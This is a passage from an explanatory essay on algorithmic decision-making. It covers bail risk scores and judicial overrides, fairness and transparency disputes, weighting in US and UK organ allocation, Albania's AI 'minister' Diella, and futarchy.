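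To find out whether the decisions improved, the researchers again had to work without knowing what some people would have done if released on a signature. Randomisation solves this problem. Suppose each group has 100 defendants, of whom the same unknown number, T, would miss court if released this way. In both groups the judge requires bail from 25 people. In the first group, 12 of those released on a signature miss court, so T − 12 of the 25 would also have missed it if released this way, and 37 − T would not. The judge has made 12 mistakes by releasing people on a signature and 37 − T by requiring bail, a total of 49 − T. In the second group only 10 miss court, and the same arithmetic gives 45 − T mistakes. The second group therefore has four fewer mistakes, whatever T is.

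In the actual trial, the score made no significant difference to the judge's mistakes, whether the researchers counted missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. An earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found hints that the score led to more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for men rated as risky, but the later analysis found no clear effect in any group.

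Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated how the recommendations would have performed without a judge. A judge had decided every case, so they could calculate only a range of possible results. Even so, the PSA alone would clearly have required bail from more people who would have behaved well without it, especially non-white defendants. For missed court dates, the judge alone was preferable to the PSA alone if a needless bail order is at least 1.63 times as bad as a wrong release. For violent crime, the judge alone was preferable at ratios of 0.35 or higher. Below these ratios the results were inconclusive, and the researchers did not find the PSA alone preferable at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

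Llama 3, a general-purpose language model from 2024, was also harsher than the judge and made more mistakes when given the same facts about each defendant. Newer models might do better, though a short list of facts about someone's record limits what any model can predict.

The trial and the New York study tested different things, so their results may not conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues trained their program on local data and compared it with judges at the same rate of jailing. The PSA uses a few rounded weights, and its recommendation comes from a formula that also reflects how much misbehaviour the county will tolerate. This formula called for bail in about 36 percent of cases, while the judge required it in 25 percent. With a more lenient cut-off, the same scores might have done as well as the judge, but the trial did not test that. The same judge also made the decisions with and without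 the score in the trial, so the results may not apply to a court whose judges are less accurate.

### When judges override the score

The judge in the Wisconsin trial overrode the recommendation in about a quarter of the cases where it was shown. Overrides would help if judges mostly made them when they knew of a broken leg, a decisive fact that the algorithm lacks. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied overrides in an American city and found that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

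The two groups of judges relied on different facts. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the better judges were less likely to release people with aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The worse judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although such an address did little to predict misconduct. The study covered only 62 judges, so the better group contained about six, and some of them may have been lucky. A court that wanted to let only its best judges override the score would have to track every judge's results for a long time to find out who they were.

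Recommendations can also influence judges without giving them new information. A judge may face public anger if a man she releases attacks someone, but she is safer if an official tool recommended the release. Albright (2024) studied a natural experiment in Kentucky, where judges received recommendations in some cases but not others, and estimated that lenient recommendations raised lenient bail decisions by 50 percent in marginal cases. Another version of the paper puts the rise at 30 to 40 percent. Albright thinks the recommendations shielded judges from some of the blame for mistakes. In the Patriot case, by contrast, a human operator took the blame for a machine's error.

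That may be useful if judges had been jailing people mainly to protect themselves. But it also lets whoever sets the cut-off for a lenient recommendation influence how many people go free, even though the judge keeps the formal authority.

### When people and AI do better together

In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments on many kinds of tasks, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. A judge with a good risk score may therefore do no better than the more accurate of the two would alone, even though each can be used to catch the other's mistakes.

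Combinations of people and AI tended to beat either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 percent of the time and people 55 percent. People using the AI were right 69 percent of the time, and they rejected some of its correct answers. Combinations did worse at decision tasks, such as classifying or forecasting, than at creating text or images.

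The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so they mostly involved weaker AI than is available now. Better AI would not necessarily remove the problem, since people lower the joint result mainly when the AI performs better than they do. Ben Green and Yiling Chen's experiment on bail predictions shows the same pattern. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that participants who saw an algorithm's advice predicted better than those who did not, but still significantly worse than the algorithm.

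How the person and the machine share the work can change this. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 1,600 people played a game about fighting a spreading wildfire. An AI agent scored the possible moves, the system removed those that scored too far below the best one, and the player had to choose from the rest. With a suitable cut-off, these players did about 30 percent better than people playing alone and more than 2 percent better than the AI agent.

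In this arrangement, players can't override the AI with a move it rates as terrible, but they can use what they notice to choose among several good moves. A court could similarly let judges choose freely in borderline cases and fix the outcome in clear ones. But the game has one agreed score, while a court would first have to decide what counts as a terrible decision. In the cases where the program is most confident, judges would also lose the power to act on a decisive fact that the program doesn't take into account.

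### The best machine to delegate to

Another possibility is to hand some cases over to a machine entirely. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that the machine that makes the fewest mistakes on its own can be the wrong choice.

In their model, the person and the machine each see only some of the facts. The person looks at what kind of case she has, compares her own expected performance with the machine's, and delegates if the machine is better. She doesn't review its answer afterwards. One of their examples is a program that books flights. Suppose, with invented error rates, that half of a woman's trips are for business and that the program can't tell which ones:

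| Share of bookings that go wrong | Woman alone | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business trips | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Personal trips | 25% | 20% | 5% |
| All trips, working alone | 17.5% | 20% | 22.5% |
| All trips, if she delegates whenever the program is better | – | 15% | 7.5% |

Program A is more accurate alone, but the woman does better with program B. She always books her business trips herself, so B's poor performance on those trips does no harm. B's designer could make it very good at personal trips because he did not have to compromise between the two kinds.

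Designers might look for such a program by watching which cases people delegate and retraining it on those. This often works well in simulations, but it doesn't always produce the best program to delegate to, because people change what they delegate as the program changes. In general, finding the best one can take an impractical amount of computation.

For bail, this suggests designing a score for the cases that judges handle badly. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated that the Wisconsin judge should follow the PSA only when its scores for missing court and for new crime were both relatively high and it also flagged a risk of violence. Kleinberg and colleagues likewise found that judges had particular trouble with high-risk defendants. But even showing the score only in the best-chosen cases would have lowered the Wisconsin judge's error rate by only about one percentage point.

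There may be another reason to avoid the most accurate machine. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua studied recruiters who worked with AI of different quality. Those with lower-quality AI learned to work with it better and improved their performance. This effect came from the more experienced recruiters. Someone who expects the AI to make mistakes has more reason to keep thinking. But it would be odd to make a risk score worse on purpose when its mistakes could put people in jail.

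### How many people to jail for each crime prevented

A judge can't decide whom to jail from a risk score alone, even if the score is perfectly calibrated, meaning that, for example, 20 percent of people with a 20 percent risk miss court. If she sets the cut-off at 20 percent, then among people right at the cut-off she jails four who would have come to court for every one who would not. At 50 percent the ratio is one to one. By the same formula as for collision alerts, a cut-off of 20 percent makes sense if a missed court date is four times as bad as a needless detention. But a needless alert usually distracts a pilot for a moment, while a needless detention can take weeks of a defendant's life in order to protect other people.

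Kleinberg and colleagues' program could be used either to prevent up to a quarter of crimes or to release up to two-fifths of the people in jail, and the data don't determine which a city should prefer. Some judges may be stricter than others partly because they weigh these goals differently, whereas a program with a single cut-off would apply the same trade-off to every defendant. This would be fairer to defendants who happen to get a strict judge, provided that someone with the authority to set the cut-off did so openly.

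The choice of what to predict also matters. "Failure to appear" covers both missing a court date because the bus was late and fleeing the country. Records of new arrests are worse in one respect, because they depend on where the police look as well as on who commits crimes.

Some people think a person's risk is not a good enough reason to jail him before trial, however accurately an algorithm predicts it. New York's bail reform, which took effect in January 2020 and which legislators later narrowed, released most people accused of nonviolent offences without bail, whatever their risk. Yale Scientific quotes Dressel, a researcher who has studied risk scores, in support of the reform: "We shouldn't sacrifice anyone's liberty until they've had a fair trial". A court can accept this view for shoplifters and still want to predict violence, but an algorithm can't determine where to draw the line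 between them.

### Two kinds of equal treatment

In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial risk score, in a Florida county. They found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a high-risk label. The company replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims could be true, as an example with invented numbers shows:

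| Per 1,000 defendants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would be rearrested if released | 400 | 200 |
| Would not be rearrested | 600 | 800 |
| High-risk label, and would be rearrested | 240 | 120 |
| High-risk label, but would not be | 160 | 80 |
| Share of high-risk labels that are correct | 60% | 60% |
| Share of harmless people with a high-risk label | 27% | 10% |

The label is equally reliable in both groups, and in each group 60 percent of the people who are later rearrested receive it. But among people who are not rearrested, those in group A are almost three times as likely to receive it. Unless the groups have the same rate of rearrest or the predictions are perfect, no score can make the labels equally reliable and also give both groups the same error rates. Engineers can adjust the score to meet either standard, so someone has to decide which matters more.

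The same arithmetic applies to human judges' decisions, so this isn't a reason to prefer them, and their unfairness is harder to measure. But studies of risk scores usually check only whether the predictions are equally reliable, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that checking error rates as well might have led to a less reassuring conclusion.

### The right to reasons

A defendant may want to know why a court considers him dangerous so that he can dispute it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court heard the appeal of Eric Loomis, who had received six years in prison after a COMPAS report rated him a high risk. The company that made COMPAS treated its method as a trade secret. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score without knowing how it was calculated, and that his sentence should rest on his own case rather than on statistics about other people.

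The court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and public records that went into the score, and that the judge had given other reasons for the sentence. But it ruled that judges must not let a score determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that reports must include a warning to judges about the score's limits, including the secrecy of the method. The same problem can arise at a bail hearing.

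The warnings don't give the defendant the reasons he asked for. Without seeing the weights, neither he nor the judge can show that the program counted an old conviction too heavily. This is an argument against secret scores, not all scores, since anyone can look up how many points the PSA gives for each factor. A more accurate program may be harder to explain, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found mixed evidence on whether complex machine learning predicts crime better than older, simpler methods. A court may therefore not have to give up much accuracy to use a score it can explain.

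The reasons judges give can be unreliable too. Judges say that they weigh many factors when they set bail, but in one experiment a rule using only two factors best described the decisions of about three-quarters of the participants. A published formula at least shows how the risk score was calculated. But a judge can give a reason that responds to the defendant's own account, such as that he missed court last year because he was in hospital. The defendant can appeal if that reason is legally unsound, even if it doesn't fully describe how the judge reached the decision.

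### A duty to have someone watching

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many used by courts and police. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that in July 2026 an amendment took effect that postponed them, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as courts.

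Ben Green, who ran the bail experiment with Chen, criticised such duties in a 2022 study of 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that most people can't do what the policies expect of them. People override good advice and accept bad advice, and training or explanations don't reliably help. The policies can then do harm, because an agency may adopt a flawed system because it expects a person to catch the errors. If that person misses them, the agency and the supplier can blame him or her.

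Defenders of Article 14 can reply that the same law requires high-risk systems to meet standards for data, accuracy and documentation, so a provider can't excuse a bad system by pointing to the person who watches it. Green's worry about passive approval doesn't fit judges very well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that judges often override the recommendations, with no sign so far that they rely on scores too much. In one study, the recommendations' influence declined over time. Removing the power to override would also leave nobody to act on the defendant's broken leg or to hear him.

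This is a good reason to keep a judge involved, but it doesn't show that she will catch the score's mistakes, and frequent overrides aren't reassuring if most are no better than random. Green doesn't propose removing people either. He wants an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that people can oversee it in practice, and to submit its case to public review. Article 14 requires that effective oversight be possible, but not a trial comparing decisions made with and without the system. Dane County ran such a trial, and its interim results would not have justified adopting the score on grounds of accuracy.

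## Organ allocation, where people set the weights and a computer ranks the patients

When a donor's lungs become available in the United States, a computer ranks the patients who could receive them, using a formula whose weights people chose in advance. This is close to the common answer, since people make the value judgement and the machine does the arithmetic. But one set of weights governs thousands of decisions, so a mistake in it affects everyone on the list.

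The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the rules. It connects transplant hospitals with the organisations that collect organs, and is overseen by a federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA).

### How the lung score works

Until March 2023 the network sorted patients into groups, such as those who had the donor's blood type and were at a hospital within 250 nautical miles. It offered the lungs to everyone in one group before moving to the next, so a very ill patient just outside the circle could lose to a healthier one just inside it. The network then replaced the groups with a composite score of up to 100 points. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) gives the original weights and the ones that replaced them in May 2026:

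| What earns points | Weight from 2023 | Weight from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Short expected survival without a transplant (next year) | 25 | 23.6 |
| Long expected survival after a transplant (five years) | 25 | 23.6 |
| Blood type compatible with few donors | 5 | 4.7 |
| Antibodies that rule out many donors | 5 | 4.7 |
| Height compatible with few donors | 5 | 4.7 |
| Joined the list before age 18 | 20 | 18.9 |
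| Once donated an organ | 5 | 4.7 |
| Hospital close to the donor | 10 | 15 |

OPTN's *A Guide to Calculating the Lung Composite Allocation Score* explains that the computer rates the patient from 0 to 100 percent on each factor, multiplies each rating by its weight and adds up the results.

The ratings contain value judgements too. A patient who would probably live 300 of the next 365 days without a transplant gets an urgency rating of about 3 percent. At 200 days the rating is 14 percent, and at 100 days it is 39 percent. Going from 200 days to 100 raises the rating more than twice as much as going from 300 to 200. The network chose this curve to separate the most urgent patients from everyone else. A straight line would have favoured different people, even with the same weights.

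### How the network chose the weights

In 2020, the network asked the public for advice through *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Organs Project* (Alcorn, 2020). Patients, clinicians and anyone else interested could also take part in an exercise in which they compared the goals two at a time and stated which mattered more and by how much. With only two goals, someone who thought urgency three times as important as distance would give urgency a weight of 75 and distance a weight of 25. With more goals, the method finds the weights that best fit all of a participant's answers, and it can detect answers that contradict each other.

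*A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy* fitted a statistical model to 7,000 ranked lists from 2018 to estimate how much weight the old rules had implicitly given each factor. A committee can use these estimates to see how far a new score would depart from existing practice, but they don't show whether that practice was right.

According to Valapour, who studied the new score before it took effect, several rounds of this kind of analysis led to weights of 15 percent for biological disadvantage and 20 percent for patient access, which covers children and past donors. The committee wanted to see the consequences before it set the weights for urgency, survival and distance, so her team simulated different options. Physician's Weekly reports that in the simulations, deaths on the waiting list fell by 36 to 47 percent compared with the old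 system, and fell most when distance counted for little. The Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance's *Changes in Lung Allocation* (2021) describes an online tool that let people change the weights and see how the order of patients changed.

### Why accurate facts don't settle the weights

Suppose two patients, Anna and Ben, need the same pair of lungs, and the computer ranks them only by urgency and expected survival. Anna is more likely to die soon without a transplant, but Ben is likely to live longer after one.

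| | Urgency rating | Survival rating | Score if both count equally | Score if survival counts for 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80 | 40 | 60 | 56 |
| Ben | 50 | 65 | 57.5 | 59 |

If urgency and survival have equal weight, Anna gets the lungs. If survival counts for 60 percent, Ben gets them, although neither patient has changed. The order switches when urgency's weight falls below about 45 percent.

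Even if the ratings in the table predicted perfectly what will happen to Anna and Ben, the network would still have to choose between the last two columns. The weights express how much it matters to rescue the person in most danger compared with getting the most years from the lungs, and no measurement of a patient can determine that. The engineers who set the penalties in ACAS X faced the same kind of choice.

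Someone could object that this makes the weights sound like a matter of taste, when better information and reasoning can improve them. A new fact can make the weights irrelevant. If a scan showed that Ben would die sooner than Anna without the transplant, he would be ahead on both criteria and rank first under any weights. Better measurement can also show that a score misses part of what it was meant to capture. Medical Laboratory Observer's *Proposed scoring system may enhance equity in organ transplantation* (2024) reports a proposal to estimate the supply of suitable organs from a patient's blood type and height together, because separate allowances for each may understate the disadvantage of a short patient with a hard-to-match blood type.

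People may also change their weights when they learn the consequences. Someone who wants distance to count heavily because flights are expensive may reconsider after seeing a simulation in which more patients die waiting. And if someone wants patients of every blood type to have the same chance but supports weights that give one type a much lower chance, others can point out the mistake.

The objection is right, and it is a good reason to simulate weights before adopting them. Simulations narrow the disagreement, but two people who have seen the same results and reasoned carefully can still disagree about Anna and Ben.

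### Turning survey answers into a rule

In 2018 Rachel Freedman and colleagues tried to build the public's priorities into an algorithm for kidney exchange. In such an exchange, people who can't give a kidney to a relative because they are incompatible swap recipients with other donors in the same position. The usual algorithm looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants. Several sets often tie, and the algorithm then picks one in a way that has nothing to do with the patients.

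The researchers first asked people online which characteristics should matter, and chose age, drinking and general health from the answers. They then invented eight patients who were 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and were either healthy or had skin cancer in remission. Other respondents saw a series of pairs of these patients and chose who should get a kidney in each pair.

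A statistical model turned the choices into a score for each type of patient. If two patients have scores a and b, the model predicts that people will choose the first a ÷ (a + b) of the time. The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank had the highest score, 1. An otherwise identical heavy drinker scored about 0.10, and an otherwise identical 70-year-old about 0.07. Respondents would therefore be expected to choose the light drinker over the heavy drinker about 91 percent of the time. Freedman and colleagues used these scores only to break ties, so the number of transplants stayed the same. In simulations, the types of patient that respondents favoured received kidneys more often, and the others less often.

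One problem is that the scores measure how often people prefer a patient, but the algorithm adds them up as if they measured how strong each patient's claim is. If everybody thought the light drinker's claim was very slightly stronger, he would win every comparison and the heavy drinker's score would be close to zero. Adding the scores also ranks pairs of patients against each other, which no respondent had done. For example, a 30-year-old light drinker with cancer in remission scored about 0.24, so two such patients have a lower total than one patient from the top of the list and one from the bottom.

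The answers may not be stable either. In a 2024 study by some of the same researchers, people who saw the same difficult kidney choices on different days changed their answers about 10 to 18 percent of the time. Averaging the answers also hides minority views, such as the view that a 70-year-old should have the same chance as anyone else. And a popular answer can be unfair. Respondents may have ranked heavy drinkers lower to punish them, though some people drink heavily because they are addicted.

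These are strong objections to using a survey as the rule itself, though Freedman and colleagues offered theirs as a demonstration, not a finished policy. Their defenders can reply that somebody has to break the ties, and that a programmer's arbitrary choice has even less public support. The lung network avoided some of the difficulty by treating people's answers as advice to a committee, which could look at the consequences and depart from that advice.

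### The blood type that fell behind

Patients of any blood type can accept lungs from a type O donor, but type O patients can accept lungs only from type O donors. About half of donors are type O. Under the old groups, lungs went first to people with the donor's blood type, which protected type O patients. The new score replaced this protection with points, but its original formula gave a type O patient less than half a point of the five available.

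The designers expected this to be enough because their simulation had an error. As OPTN's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase* explains, the simulation did not screen out incompatible blood types, so simulated type O patients could receive lungs that real type O patients could not use. The software that ranked real patients screened correctly and applied the formula exactly as written, and type O patients lost lungs to people who had other options.

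Routine monitoring revealed the problem. OPTN's *Early Lung Monitoring Report Shows Increase in Transplants* compared the first months of the new system with a period before it. Total transplants had risen, but transplants for type O patients had fallen from 308 to 276. The lung committee saw the report on 13 July 2023, four months after the score took effect.

The committee could propose a correction, but only the network's Board of Directors could adopt one. A special public comment period ran from 24 August to 7 September, according to UNOS, the contractor that ran the system. The Board approved the change on 22 September, according to a policy notice from OPTN (2023). UNOS's *Implementation notice* (2023) shows that type O patients began receiving the full five points on 27 September. The correction took 11 weeks from the committee's meeting, and the faulty formula was in use for six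 and a half months.

That is quick for a national policy, but some type O patients who would otherwise have received lungs presumably died in those months. Everyone agreed that blood type shouldn't put patients at a disadvantage, and the figures showed that it did, so nobody had to rethink what the score was for.

The correction helped but did not close the gap. A committee summary by OPTN (2025) compares the two years after the correction with the two years before the composite score. Type O patients died less often on the waiting list and received transplants at a higher rate, but the transplant rate rose more for other blood types. In simulations, raising the weight on blood type to as much as 50 percent narrowed the gap without eliminating it, and total deaths and travel distance hardly changed.

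### Five years of benefit in Britain

The UK's liver score has a problem that is harder to correct, because people disagree about whether it is an error. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that allocates organs in Britain, introduced the Transplant Benefit Score in March 2018. For most livers from deceased donors, the computer predicts how long each patient would live with the transplant and without it, counting only the next five years, and ranks patients by the difference.

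This limit matters most to young patients. Suppose a 30-year-old would live two years without a new liver and 40 years with it, while a 65-year-old would live six months without one and 15 years with it. The younger patient gains 38 years and the older one 14.5. If the calculation stops at five years, the younger patient gains only 3 and the older one 4.5, so the liver goes to the older patient.

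In 2024 Attia and colleagues in Edinburgh applied the score to the records of about 1,800 patients. Younger and older patients were equally ill by the usual measures. The score predicted that patients aged 60 or over would survive about 260 days without a transplant, and those aged 25 to 49 about 860 days. Predicted survival with a transplant was close to 1,600 days in both groups, not far below the maximum of 1,826. The estimated benefit was therefore nearly twice as large for the older patients. Some younger patients had to become dangerously ill before they were likely to be offered an organ.

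Doctors and patients had noticed that young people were waiting a long time, and the Financial Times brought the issue to wide attention in November 2023, more than five years after the scheme began. NHS Blood and Transplant can change the score and takes advice from a committee of liver specialists. In late 2024 the five-year limit was still in place.

The limit can be defended, because predictions over 20 years would be much less reliable and a formula that counted every remaining year would push older patients far down the list. Deaths on the waiting list also fell after the scheme began, and death rates became more equal across age groups. Critics, including the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his colleagues, argue that a seemingly technical decision excluded much of the benefit to young people. They seem right that the limit needed an open debate, because the number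 of years counted largely determines how much a patient's age matters. More accurate five-year predictions would not solve that problem.

### The 2026 weights for lungs

The latest dispute in the United States is about distance. After the composite score took effect in 2023, the median distance between donor and transplant hospital rose from 193 to 344 nautical miles. HRSA also found a rise in "allocation out of sequence", in which staff offer an organ to someone other than the next patient on the list. In 2024 this happened to about 15 percent of lungs.

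Organisations may skip ahead partly because donated lungs deteriorate while they work through a long list of distant hospitals. At the lung committee's November 2025 meeting, a member explained that hospitals have an hour to answer the first notice and then 30 minutes for each patient, so working through 20 patients could take 11 hours (OPTN, 2025).

HRSA wanted a score that people would follow. The committee considered giving distance more weight, but members worried about children, short patients and deaths on the waiting list. Allocation out of sequence was already declining, and some thought a certain amount of it kept lungs from being wasted. Twelve members voted to change nothing for now. The vice chair then asked which option they would choose if the Board insisted. Nine chose a weight of 15 percent with a steeper penalty beyond 400 nautical miles, and three abstained.

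Three days later the Board adopted that option as an emergency measure by 30 votes to 2, according to its meeting summary (OPTN 2025). The modelling had linked weights above 15 percent to more deaths on the waiting list. The new weights took effect in May 2026.

The change is larger than the rise from 10 to 15 percent alone, because the points now also fall much faster with distance. Suppose two adults differ only in urgency and location. One is 30 nautical miles from the donor and would probably live 300 of the next 365 days without a transplant. The other is 800 nautical miles away. Under the network's formulas, the distant patient used to rank first if she would probably live fewer than about 208 of those days without a transplant. Now she ranks first only if she would probably live fewer than about 104.

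The Board can argue that a carefully weighted list does little for a patient whom staff skip. But in comments on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, the directors of Tampa General Hospital's lung programme pointed out that hospitals unwilling to travel can already decline distant offers. They feared that older patients with scarred lungs, whose disease can progress quickly, would have to wait longer. Another commenter, Neeraj Sinha, objected that the Board had taken points from type O patients to solve an unrelated problem, less than three years after correcting the first mistake. He also doubted that the change was an emergency, since it took six months to implement.

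In 2023 the public could comment before the Board changed the points for blood type, but this time the comment period came after the Board's decision. The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, joined the International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation in opposing the change before comments closed on 3 July. The new weights expire 12 months after they took effect unless the Board adopts or replaces them. The agenda for the Board's August meeting (OPTN, 2026) listed no vote on them.

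Some of this disagreement is about facts. Within a year or two, monitoring may show whether staff follow the list more closely and whether more patients die. However, a representative of the registry that analyses transplant data warned that small changes in deaths would be hard to detect quickly. The Board and its specialists could still disagree about how many extra deaths, if any, are acceptable for the sake of an orderly system.

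### What doctors and patients still decide

A patient with a high score gets an offer of lungs, which she or her doctors can refuse. The surgeon may think the lungs are too damaged or the wrong size, or the patient may be too ill that day to survive the operation. If they decline, the offer passes to the next person on the list. Refusing an offer doesn't lower the patient's score for later ones.

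Doctors also decide whom to put on the waiting list, and the formula ranks only the patients they list. If they think the score understates a patient's need, they can ask a review board for an exception. The exception allows for cases like the broken leg in Meehl's example, a decisive fact that the rule leaves out, but the treating doctor has to persuade the board before the ranking changes. The number of patients with at least one such request rose from 38 to 120 in the first months of the composite score. Some doctors may have been finding facts that the formula missed, and others may have been trying to move their own patients up.

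This discretion can also work against patients. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, a 2026 review, found that patients at hospitals that are cautious about accepting organs remain at a disadvantage under the new score. Two patients with the same score can have very different chances of a transplant if one's surgeon often declines lungs that the other's would use.

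## Government decisions and the proposal to hand them to AI

The computer that ranks lung patients applies weights that a committee chose. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, promised to give an AI system called Diella much more authority. He named it a minister and announced that it would award the government's contracts.

### Albania's AI minister

Diella, whose name means "sun", appears on screen as a woman in traditional dress. Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim* quotes the government's account of its earlier work. It started in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the state's website for public services. By September it had handled 972,000 interactions, and 36,000 documents carried its digital seal. This was clerical work, such as helping a citizen obtain a certificate.

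Rama's plan for Diella was much more ambitious. According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, he promised that it would manage and award all public tenders, in which companies bid for government work, and that tenders would become completely free of corruption. Public tenders have a long history of scandal in Albania, which hopes to join the European Union by 2030. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* quotes him as saying, "Diella never sleeps, she doesn't need to be paid, she has no personal interests." The government didn't explain how people would oversee the system or stop anyone from manipulating it.

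Diella received no legal authority. The president's decrees made Rama directly responsible for it, as Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama’s new cabinet and virtual minister* notes. The avatar therefore used Rama's speaking time when it first addressed parliament. It said it had been hurt by people calling it unconstitutional, according to Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*.

The opposition Democratic Party had called it unconstitutional, and 39 of its members of parliament challenged the decrees in the Constitutional Court. NOA's *Kushtetuesja çon 'Diellën' në seancë plenare* (2025) reports their argument that only parliament can create a body with the rank of a ministry. The court rejected their request by a majority on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons a month later. According to 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026), the judges regarded Diella as a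 software platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently, so it had never joined the cabinet. They also found that the members of parliament had no standing to bring a dispute about the powers of other institutions, and did not examine the merits of their claims.

In effect, the government won because the AI it called a minister was not actually one. Two judges dissented, arguing that a minister must be a human being who bears political and legal responsibility, and that presenting software as a minister was more than a matter of image.

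The majority did set limits for the future. Using AI cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power, and the official who holds that power by law always remains responsible. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) adds that institutions must ensure human oversight and be able to suspend a system if someone may have tampered with its data.

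Critics have been more suspicious of Diella's makers than of the software. 24 Ore's *Diella, ministrja virtuale kundër korrupsionit, u krijua nga një agjenci nën hetim* reports, citing OCCRP's investigative journalists, that the agency that created Diella is under investigation over rigged tenders. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, called the system a smokescreen for embezzlement. The investigation does not establish guilt, and these allegations don't show that Diella favoured any bidder. Separately, the actor Anila Bisha has sued the government, alleging that it used her face and voice for the avatar without permission (bne IntelliNews' *Albanian actor says government used her likeness for ‘AI minister’* (2026)).

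Diella may not have had the chance to favour anyone. In MIA's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, a government announcement, the economy minister gives a target of autumn the following year, probably 2027, for bringing AI into procurement, which would be two years after Rama's promise. In November 2026 Rama announced a second system, Gjoni, which will work on particular procurement processes. He also said anyone with concerns will be able to check each process by hand, "contrary to what was said at the beginning" (Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*).

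### What an honest machine can't fix

Even a system that nobody can bribe would leave much of the corruption in place. Suppose a ministry wants a mountain road and three companies bid €20 million, €22 million and €29 million. The official who wrote the tender required bidders to have built 40 kilometres of mountain road in the past three years. Only the highest bidder, which his cousin owns, has done so. The software correctly rejects the two cheaper bids, and the state pays €9 million more than it needed to.

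Comparing bids against written criteria is a bounded or nearly bounded task, and software can do it consistently. Software could also help catch the official by comparing his tender with hundreds of others and flagging the unusual requirement. But experience on mountain roads may be worth paying for, so someone still has to judge whether the requirement is reasonable. A minister also has to decide first whether to build a road or a clinic, and cannot do that from the bidders' documents.

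Rama's change of position on checking by hand therefore improves the plan. A losing bidder who can inspect the process can challenge the requirement as well as the scoring, whereas a closed system would have made the cousin's contract look neutral.

### Vote on values, bet on beliefs

In 2000 the American economist Robin Hanson proposed a form of government he calls futarchy. Voters would still elect representatives, but the representatives would only decide what the country wants, by writing a formula for national welfare that might combine income, health, leisure and the state of the environment. Betting markets would then determine the policies.

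Suppose the welfare index stands at 100 and someone proposes a railway. Traders buy and sell a contract that will pay €1 for each point of the index in ten years. They trade it in two markets, one that counts only if the country builds the railway and one that counts only if it doesn't. If the price is €104 in the first market and €101 in the second, traders expect the railway to add three points, so the country builds it. The organisers then cancel all trades in the second market and refund the money.

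A trader who thinks the index will be only 100 if the country builds the railway can sell at €104 and expect to make €4 on each contract. People who know something useful therefore have a reason to bet, and those who are often wrong lose money and influence. By contrast, a minister who confidently makes a wrong forecast may have left office before anyone discovers the mistake.

Companies could try to buy the result they want. But a builder that pushes up the price in the first market offers easy profits to anyone who knows better. Hanson and colleagues ran a laboratory market in which traders who were paid to distort prices did not make them less accurate. It is uncertain whether this would hold for a whole country, where a builder might willingly lose €10 million in the market to win a contract worth €1 billion.

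Another problem is that prices can show which policies go along with good results rather than which ones cause them. If officials keep the final say and build railways only when they privately expect a boom, the index will be higher when they build, even if the railway does nothing. Hanson's own version reduces this problem because the price itself triggers the decision. Deciding a few proposals at random would also help.

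The formula is harder to get right. It works like the objective function in a collision-avoidance system, so anything the representatives leave out has no effect on the decision. If the index measures average income but not how income is distributed, the markets may approve a dam that makes most people slightly richer and floods one village. The representatives could amend the formula afterwards, but the village would already be flooded. Hanson can fairly answer that present governments also build dams that flood villages, usually without stating what they are trying to maximise.

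### The engine and the steering wheel

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggested another division in a 2025 essay titled "AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel". He was concerned with groups too large for everyone to study every question. A single vote hardly affects the outcome, so most voters have little reason to inform themselves. Those who follow a well-known person's advice concentrate power in that person's hands. Buterin proposed that people make a few careful judgements and that AI extend them to a very large number of decisions.

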